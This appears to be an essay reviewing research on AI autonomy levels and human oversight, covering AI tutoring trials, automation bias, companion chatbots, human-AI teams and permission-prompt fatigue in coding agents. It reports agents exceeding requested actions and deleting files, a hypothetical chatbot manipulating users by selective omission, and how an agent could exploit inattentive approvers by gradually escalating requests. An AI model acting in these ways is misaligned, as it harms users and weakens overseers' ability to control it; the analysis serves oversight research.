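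AI may also affect how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve a series of fraction problems. Some of them could use GPT-5 in a sidebar until it was removed without warning. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, which had a final sample of 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

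The session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions, and pay didn't depend on correct answers. The result probably reflects a brief drop in effort or a lack of warm-up rather than a lost ability. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up with daily use, but they didn't test this.

### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

If AI does harm by letting people skip practice, a tutor that makes them practise should do better. An early trial seemed to confirm this. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes how University of Pennsylvania researchers randomly assigned the classrooms of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise maths with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48%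 more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the later test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well on the test.

The hints may not be the only reason the hint version led to better results. The researchers had also given that version the correct solutions, while ordinary ChatGPT got only half the problems right. Some students who used ordinary ChatGPT may have done badly because it taught them wrong methods.

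Later trials used AI in other ways. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone built maths lessons around the company's AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in Tennessee who could choose to consult a tutor during maths practice. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) and Playtech's *AI la facultate* cover a trial in which the University of Maryland added an AI assistant to some of its course websites. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) and *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) each report an experiment that gave university students AI while they studied new material.

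| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 in Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | Test scores up 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils at 18 middle schools | Optional, during practice | Scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, much like practice without AI |
| Playtech, on Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Optional, on the course website | Grades down 4.1 points out of 100 between sections of the same course |
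| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Free use while learning a topic and writing an essay | Test scores up 0.27 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | Alongside a textbook | Test scores up 0.23 SD |

(SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Google's gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.)

Some of the disagreement comes from how much students used the AI. In Tennessee, the median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Students mainly sought direct answers in just 5% of conversations. The study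 there measured the gain from the whole lesson plan, so we can't tell how much of it came from the AI. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

The Maryland result is harder to interpret. Fewer than 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole fall in grades came from those students, they would have lost about 28 points on average, which is hard to believe. Having the assistant available may have discouraged other students from visiting their instructors, as Maryland Today suggests, or the fall may be partly chance. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 2.9 points and not statistically significant. The trial is a warning about adding AI to courses without a plan, but it's weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor damages learning.

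Guidance on how to use AI doesn't fully explain how much students learn either. Contractor and Reyes describe one experiment in which 95 undergraduates gained 0.86 SD with a structured way of prompting and almost nothing without it. In another, written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made no difference to 572 students learning Esperanto. Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. However, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from AI that instructors designed for their own courses.

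The type of learning may matter more. Students who gained from an ordinary chatbot were mostly trying to understand new material, where it helps to be able to ask for an explanation. The people who did worse were mostly practising a procedure, such as solving equations or writing code, and asking for the answer replaces that practice. This pattern is tentative, since no single trial compared the two types of task. The trials also provide little evidence about lasting effects, although the gain persisted when Contractor and Reyes retested their students a week later.

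### Trusting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor might remove harmless tissue because the software put a box around it, or miss a polyp because no box appeared and she looked less carefully. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which doctors who have seen the software make mistakes start ignoring its good advice. Telling people to be more suspicious can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

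Over-trust can increase while results improve. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its user catches 60 of those errors, so 40 get through. A better version is wrong in only 20 cases, but the user now sees mistakes so rarely that they check less and catch only two, so 18 get through. Fewer people suffer from bad advice, even though the user misses 90% of the errors instead of 40%. The danger is that the adviser may later be used on a type of case it handles badly, after the user has stopped checking.

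Checking an AI's output takes effort that people may not notice. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased programmers' measured mental workload, even though the work felt easier. Some participants described comparing the AI's explanation with the code. The extra workload was about the same for short and long programs, which suggests it came more from dealing with the AI than from the difficulty of the code.

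In the survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of programmers named reduced understanding of AI-written code as a challenge, and the same share named loss of skill. Even so, 44.5% said they mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code. A survey can't show whether that trust is excessive, because that depends on the code's quality.

A trial with teachers comes closer to measuring the consequences of relying on AI at work. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers randomly gave some teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant, which they used mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, the students of teachers who had the assistant found classes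 less interesting and enjoyable. Their average achievement didn't change, but achievement fell among those whose teachers had been weaker to begin with.

Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that strong teachers revise what the AI writes and weak ones use it unchanged. If he is right, the weak teachers are over-trusting the AI, and the harm falls on students who never consulted it. The researchers can't confirm this because they didn't observe lessons or examine the materials, and their trial measured only the effect of having the assistant. A direct test of over-trust would give professionals advice that the experimenters knew to be wrong, then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who received no advice.

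Employers can also make advice hard to refuse. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who used AI at work. The six doctors said that they made the final decision and were accountable for it, and one radiologist called the human "still the gold standard". In some management jobs, however, staff were now expected to follow the AI's recommendations. Such a system is still classed as a consultant, but staff who disagree with it have to justify their decision. The same pressure can lead people to approve an agent's requests out of habit. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common such expectations are, but they do show that a system described as a consultant may give its users less choice than the description implies.

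### When the adviser has another aim

When people trust an AI's advice too much, the problem is often just that the advice is wrong. Manipulative advice serves someone else's purpose, and a careful check of the facts may not reveal it. Targeted manipulation also uses information about the person being advised.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to change his energy supplier, and one supplier has paid the chatbot's owner for favourable treatment. The chatbot has a record of his earlier conversations, which show that he worries about money and hates paperwork. It tells him about the supplier's low first-year price and one-page form, but leaves out the steep increase in the second year. A customer who cares about the climate hears about wind farms instead. Every statement is true, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the problem. To notice it, the man would have to know what the chatbot had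 left out, or see what it told other people.

None of this requires much autonomy, since the man asked for advice and made the decision himself. Morris and colleagues expect that, until AI reaches their Expert standard across most tasks, its risks will come more from what people do with it than from the AI's own aims. This example fits, because the manipulator is a company. They lean towards including persuasion in tests of dangerous capabilities, because the same skill has good and bad uses, but they warn that a public test could help malicious developers train for it.

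Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself, since a good argument does that too. An experiment that asks for people's opinions straight after a conversation with an AI measures a short-term effect. Evidence of lasting harm would require asking them again weeks later, and checking whether the AI had misled them or changed what they did. To show that targeting matters, researchers would also need to compare the personalised argument with an equally good one written for everybody. (Emotional attachment to a chatbot might make its advice more persuasive, but that is mainly a concern at Level 3.)

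### Is a recommender system a consultant?

Morris and colleagues place recommender systems, which choose which videos or songs to offer, at Level 2 (AI as a consultant) when people get most of their entertainment that way. But a consultant in their scheme has a substantive role only when a person calls on it, and a recommender keeps choosing items without being asked for each one.

It makes more sense to classify each use of the app than to count opening it as the request. Otherwise, a payment agent that someone switched on once and left running for a year would also be a consultant. Someone who asks for a comedy under two hours and picks from five suggestions is consulting the system. Someone who watches an endless feed is closer to Level 4, because the system leads and the person mostly provides feedback by watching or skipping. If the next video starts after a countdown unless the viewer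 stops it, this matches step 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person has a limited time to veto an action.

The detection software in colonoscopy also runs continuously once a doctor turns it on, but the doctor still sees the whole picture, including everything the software didn't mark. A viewer never sees most of the videos that the recommender passed over, so they can't judge the selection. That makes gradual radicalisation, one of the risks Morris and colleagues list at Level 2, hard for the viewer to notice, since each video may be only slightly more extreme than the last. The recommender has very little agency because it can only choose the next video. Turning off automatic play would give the viewer back some of the choice, but the recommender would still decide which videos to offer.

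## What changes when AI becomes a collaborator?

At Level 3, the person and the AI share the decisions and the work. Unlike a consultant, which waits for a question, a collaborator can propose a goal, object to the person's plan, take on part of the job and come back with questions.

In the payment example, the agent might suggest switching off all repeat requests while it and the developer work. She refuses because customers with slow banks would be unable to pay. They split the job and work in parallel. An hour later, the agent gives her the fix to test, and she gives it the list of refunds to send.

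### Handing work back and forth

Working in parallel saves time, but the person or the agent may end up relying on outdated information. If the agent changes the format of the reference number while the developer is writing tests for the old one, the tests will fail even though both did their part correctly. Handovers are riskier. Suppose the agent has refunded 40 of 100 customers when the developer notices that some amounts are wrong and takes over. If she can't see which 40 it has paid, she may refund some of them again.

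A good interface prevents most of this with a plan that both sides can edit, a visible record of progress, and a way for the person to take control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates all three with a research task. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, keeping the data analysis for themselves and delegating the reading. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports it and the user tells it to move on. Both add findings to a shared document. If the agent starts citing references that don't exist, the user can take over and finish the job.

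Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when the user takes over. In the refund example, it should probably complete or cancel the payment in progress, stop, and show which refunds it has already sent. The developer can then take her time, unlike a driver who has to take back control of a car at high speed.

Working with AI agents takes coordination, even when the tools are good. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI agents, usually Claude, on problems from their own jobs. Sessions with more simultaneous work by person and agent got slightly lower collaboration ratings, but the correlation was only −0.24, and harder jobs might explain it. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions with simulated teams and found that adding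 collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Giving the team a shared memory and requiring a particular member's approval for some actions improved results, most clearly in teams of three. Because the people in these teams were simulated too, the experiment can't show how real colleagues would behave.

### Knowing when to ask

Morris and colleagues suggest that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI knows when to ask for help, can model what people know and want (psychologists call this "theory of mind"), and has some social and emotional skill.

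A question is worth asking when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong guess would do, is greater than the harm of interrupting. If there's a 5% chance that the developer would object to the agent's refund plan, and undoing it would take ten hours, then going ahead without asking would waste half an hour on average, so a two-minute question is better. A 5% chance of choosing a variable name she dislikes isn't worth a question. To use this rule, the agent needs a realistic estimate of how likely it is to be wrong and must know what its partner would mind.

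Current models are only moderately good at predicting what a partner will do. Hayati and colleagues looked at 692 pieces of work that AI produced for professionals. The professionals used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. The researchers showed models a video of each case up to the point where the AI delivered its work, then had them predict the person's response. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives equal weight to all three responses. A model that always predicted "used unchanged" would get 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra got 0.51 on a smaller sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that people would accept 71% of the work they went on to reject.

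An agent that expects approval has little reason to ask. But it's unclear how well a human colleague would do on the same forecasting test, and some of the difficulty arises because agents see only part of what users do. One architect took Claude's floor plan and rebuilt part of it in a separate design program, so Claude couldn't learn which parts had been wrong. Showing models the whole session so far didn't reliably improve their forecasts, though.

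An AI agent that completes tasks well may not collaborate well. *RealCLI* (2026) tested 33 configurations of agents that work through a computer's command line, and scored both their results and their collaboration on the same tasks. Models with similar success at the tasks could differ in how they collaborated.

### Do these teams outperform their members?

The best-known evidence predates today's agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

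| Experiments compared | Combination against the better of person or AI (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| People better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

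This analysis provides less evidence about Level 3 than its title suggests. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, which makes the AI a consultant. Only three experiments divided the job into parts in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the result for creation tasks is based on only 34 measurements.

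The last row of the table matters more as AI improves. If the pattern holds, adding a person will lower average performance on more and more tasks, because the AI will more often be the better of the two. There can still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep people involved, and a person may catch a rare but serious error that the average doesn't reveal.

Later experiments come closer to real collaboration. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The partners shared an online workspace, where the agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad.

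The teams with an AI made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people chose better images. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work. Their ads were also more alike. The researchers ran the ads on X, where they appeared about five million times, and ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

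If the gain in output per worker counts only people as workers, a human–AI team made about three-quarters as many ads as a human pair, with one person instead of two. That is still a large saving in labour. But Ju and Aral compared these teams with human pairs, not with an AI working alone, so their results don't show what the person added.

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) did include AI working alone. They held a ten-day data science contest in which 29 teams could use any AI tools, then gave the same 17 challenges to three AI agents. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the contest can't establish this because it had no teams without AI, and the agents had ten minutes per challenge while the teams had ten days. The scoring favored the agents, though, because teams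 scored zero for any challenge they skipped. The contest does show that the best eight teams added something an agent didn't produce in ten minutes, such as knowledge of the industry behind the data.

Agents may already have some of the skills of a good teammate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares models with people from earlier studies on six teamwork tasks. In one, teammates have to pool what they know to work out who caused a car crash. Every leading model chose the right driver, as did five of the seven open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 93% of human groups. However, several of the human studies were small, and a skilled teammate doesn't always make a better team, as the hotel reviews showed. To find out whether current agents improve teams, researchers would need to give the same job to people, to an agent and to both together,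 with the same time and tools.

### Why a collaborator seems like a person

The skills that make an AI a better collaborator also make it seem more human. It asks what its partner prefers, remembers the answer, disagrees politely and admits mistakes, which until recently only people did. Psychologists found decades ago that people automatically apply social rules such as politeness and turn-taking even to simple computers, and an AI that converses as an equal gives them many more cues to respond to.

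At work, this may do only modest harm. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who recognised their partner as an AI wrote fewer social messages and more about the task. Human–AI teams that chatted more were less productive and made worse ads, whereas pairs of people who chatted more produced more. The teams chose how much to chat, so other differences between them may explain this pattern. It would be a worse mistake to assume that an agent has a colleague's memory or sense of responsibility. If the developer and an agent agree on Monday never to refund more than £500 without checking, an agent that starts each session afresh won't remember on Tuesday unless someone has written the rule down, though a colleague probably would.

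People usually need more than shared work to become attached to an AI. Someone might ask a chatbot to help write a difficult message to a sister, then explain why it is difficult. The chatbot replies warmly and without criticism, and it does so at once, even at two in the morning. The next evening they return to report what the sister said, and if the chatbot has kept a record of the first conversation, the exchange begins to feel like a friendship with a history. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists easy access and not being judged among people's main reasons for seeking such company. It adds that they form these ties with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which aren't designed as companions.

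The companies say that such use is rare, yet a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with general chatbots. Both can be true, because a person who confides in a chatbot once a month counts in the survey, even though nearly all their other messages may be about recipes and spreadsheets. The center reports that 59% of these users would still rather talk to friends or family. Many also bring decisions to the chatbot, with 67% having asked about health and lifestyle and 41% about money, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. A manipulative chatbot could therefore have more influence over users who are attached to it.

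Morris and colleagues place "social interactions with AI-generated personalities" at Level 3, but a typical companion chatbot doesn't fit their definition well. It replies when someone writes to it, has almost no agency, and shares no task with its user beyond the conversation. Its division of work with the user is closer to a consultant's, and the two are equals only in how they talk. The tendency to treat AI as a person therefore depends more on its manner than on its level of autonomy, and a developer could reduce that tendency by changing the chatbot's style without changing what it does on its own.

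### Does AI companionship make people lonelier?

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but less so among heavy users.

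The trial's most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

Gallup's November 2026 study is much larger but has the same problem. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* adds that those who used it as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

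Odds differ from percentages, so if 25% of other young people were very lonely, 70% higher odds would mean about 36% of companion users were. That is a big gap, but a single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first. Gallup's researchers say that loneliness may lead people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both. The 33% is also approximate, because participants in 14 of the 16 countries weren't a random sample, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026).

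Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The Star interprets it in *Lonely?* (2026) as evidence that chatbots don't relieve loneliness and may deepen it. The researchers also tracked major life events, because a divorce, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to confide in a chatbot. But they couldn't track everything that might have both effects, and they didn't assign people to use or avoid chatbots.

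The effect may also depend on the chatbot's purpose. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a specialised chatbot called Noora and became better at showing empathy, including in real conversations. Noora's designers meant it as practice for talking to people. A companion that encourages its user to keep talking to it could have the opposite effect, and a trial of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

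### Is society changing rapidly?

The other risk that Morris and colleagues list at Level 3 is "rapid societal change". They don't explain why, and elsewhere they link such change to Competent AGI, a system that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. That makes the change a consequence of the system's capability rather than its role as a collaborator, since a system that good could also transform an industry as a consultant or by working alone.

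Personal use of AI is widespread. Besides the Gallup and Elon figures, The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Chatbots that can hold such conversations have existed for only a few years, so the habit must have spread quickly.

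It's less clear that the habit has changed young people's relationships. In the typical country Gallup surveyed, 93% of young people had at least one friend they mostly saw in person. Even if everyone without such a friend used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a friend they mostly saw in person. AI could still take time away from those friendships, but these surveys didn't follow people long enough to measure that. Ju and Aral's study of advertising teams shows that one person with an agent can replace much of a second person's labour, which could change employment quickly if it holds for many jobs. But the employer would save that labour whether the agent acted as an equal partner or took orders.

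## What changes when AI leads and a person approves?

At Level 4, the AI plans the job and does most of it. The person answers its questions, comments on its work, approves actions that could cause harm, and does the occasional subtask the AI can't, such as logging in to a bank account. A Level 3 collaborator learns about the work by doing part of it. At Level 4, the person knows mostly what the AI shows them, so although they may still have the final say, they have less information to base it on.

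### Answering questions and granting requests

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* splits this level between two user roles, consultant and approver. In its example, an agent has to format a research report. The agent asks a consultant what the report needs to do, but when the user is an approver, it picks a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation. If the approver says no, it offers other formats. The approver can also read the agent's plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments on it.

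The questions an agent asks a consultant have no default answer. If the payment agent asks the developer whether the shop would rather refund customers at once or write to them first, she has to think about the customers, at least briefly. An approver gets a yes-or-no question and can let the work continue by answering "yes" without reading the request. Approvers can therefore slide into *rubber-stamping*, or approving actions without examining them. A tired consultant can do something similar by replying "whatever you think is best", but the agent will at least detect that the reply contains no new information.

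Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for jobs with many low-stakes decisions but do not resolve its main difficulties. An agent may not know which actions are serious enough to need approval. An agent whose aims differ from its user's might also take advantage of an inattentive approver by starting with harmless requests and gradually making riskier ones.

### Why approval wears out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve actions well, a person has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. They also argue that long-term use of AI erodes the skills this requires. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but approval can fail even when the approver's skills are intact.

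Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who spends 15 seconds reading each request will read for 50 minutes a day and find a dangerous one about once a working week, after more than four hours of reading. Clicking "yes" without reading takes a second and leads to the same result 999 times out of 1,000. If she starts to skim, she will see no reason to stop for days.

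Reading a request before approving it may not help much, because coding agents often show the command they want to run but not what it will do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that didn't make its effect clear. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, which people turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because all the reports involve harm, they can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents it.

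Refusing a request also takes more effort than approving it. The agent stops until the person answers, and after a refusal someone has to find another way to do the job. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

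Some of this carelessness is sensible. In the same survey, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a bad command can't reach anything valuable. An approver who can tell which requests are harmless can ignore those and give more attention to the rest.

People don't reliably give the riskiest actions the closest review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. For at least one of the seven, 64% did so often. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. They may feel that reading the code is enough, but the code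 won't show that the agent ran a command that deleted a database.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Those who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code approved fewer of the riskiest actions without close review. These findings are based on volunteers' reports about themselves, and the 64% includes developers who often approved only one of the seven kinds of action without close review.

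### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a hurried approver would notice a dangerous request, which surveys can't show. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

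Anthropic also ran the commands past its automated check, a classifier that tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The check blocked it 937 times, or 89%. From the overlap that the company reports, we can work out all four combinations:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
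|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, and 110 would have got past both. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe but points out that the check would have let about 11% of the commands through.

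All 1,053 sessions had *nominal oversight*, since a person had to approve the command before it could run. Only 143 had *effective oversight*, which would catch a serious error. An auditor who looked only at the procedure would have found nothing wrong with the other 910.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. People often cite this fall as proof of approval fatigue, and it probably is, although testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have reached the fiftieth sooner. But five out of six testers missed the command before they'd had much chance to get tired, so giving approvers more breaks would solve only a small part of the problem.

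The testers had little reason to care what the command did. They were working in somebody else's test environment, on code that nobody would use, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was an obvious one.

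Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for most users. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that none of these problems is likely to reverse it for commands like these, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

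In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, which the company thinks is likely, even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. We can't tell from the approval rate whether people are paying attention or approving out of habit unless we also know how many requests deserved a refusal. The experiment provided that information by deliberately including one request that did.

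Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

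### Independent experiments

Other researchers have found people more alert than Anthropic did, at least in short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action individually blocked about 60% of these excessive actions and allowed 94% of the actions the job required.

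Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The participants answered only 18 prompts. Most importantly, a questionable request came up every two or three prompts, so reading them was worthwhile. The two experiments also measured different things. One of Yan's seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of participants approved it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. Part of the 60% therefore reflects which actions people like their assistants to take, rather than how carefully they read.

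Yan also tested an alternative in which people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. When later asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Overall, the group that set rules blocked only about 40% of such actions. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment can't confirm that. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended.

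Approvers also have to accept or reject finished work, where errors can be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

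Confidence was therefore a poor indicator of whether the work was sound. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though fixing a defect itself takes time. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The subgroups were very small, but the pattern fits the earlier point that people need skill in the task to recognise bad work.

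Dissanayake and colleagues also included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that appeared in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that appeared after one correct task in between. Again the numbers are tiny, and an earlier failure made no difference when averaged over all the orderings. If the effect is real, though, the extra vigilance after a visible failure fades after about one correct task.

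Similar lapses appeared in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where people supervised an agent that operates a computer. Person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third, excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems.

### Where human judgment is best spent

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

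The 39% figure shows that people read the plans and have opinions about them, which the figures for single requests can't show. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans. A user may reject a plan because they caught a mistake, but also because they prefer another approach or realised on reading it that they had asked for the wrong thing.

People have good reasons to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. A single plan covers dozens of actions, so people have fewer items to read. It is written in ordinary language and concerns what the person wants, which they are better placed to judge than the agent is. Stopping at this stage is also easy, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

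The reasons developers give for interrupting their agents fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. That must be partly because misunderstandings are more common than dangerous commands, but people also seem to be better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the task than that it is about to do something dangerous while carrying it out.

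Reviewing a plan can reveal a mistake that a person would miss when approving single actions. The flawed repair to the shop's checkout charged a customer once for two identical purchases on the same day. If the developer approves each action separately, she sees requests to edit a file, run the tests and release the new version, none of which refers to repeat purchases. A plan might include the rule "Treat two payments as duplicates if the customer, amount and date match." She can object to that rule without reading any code, because she knows that people sometimes buy two of the same thing.

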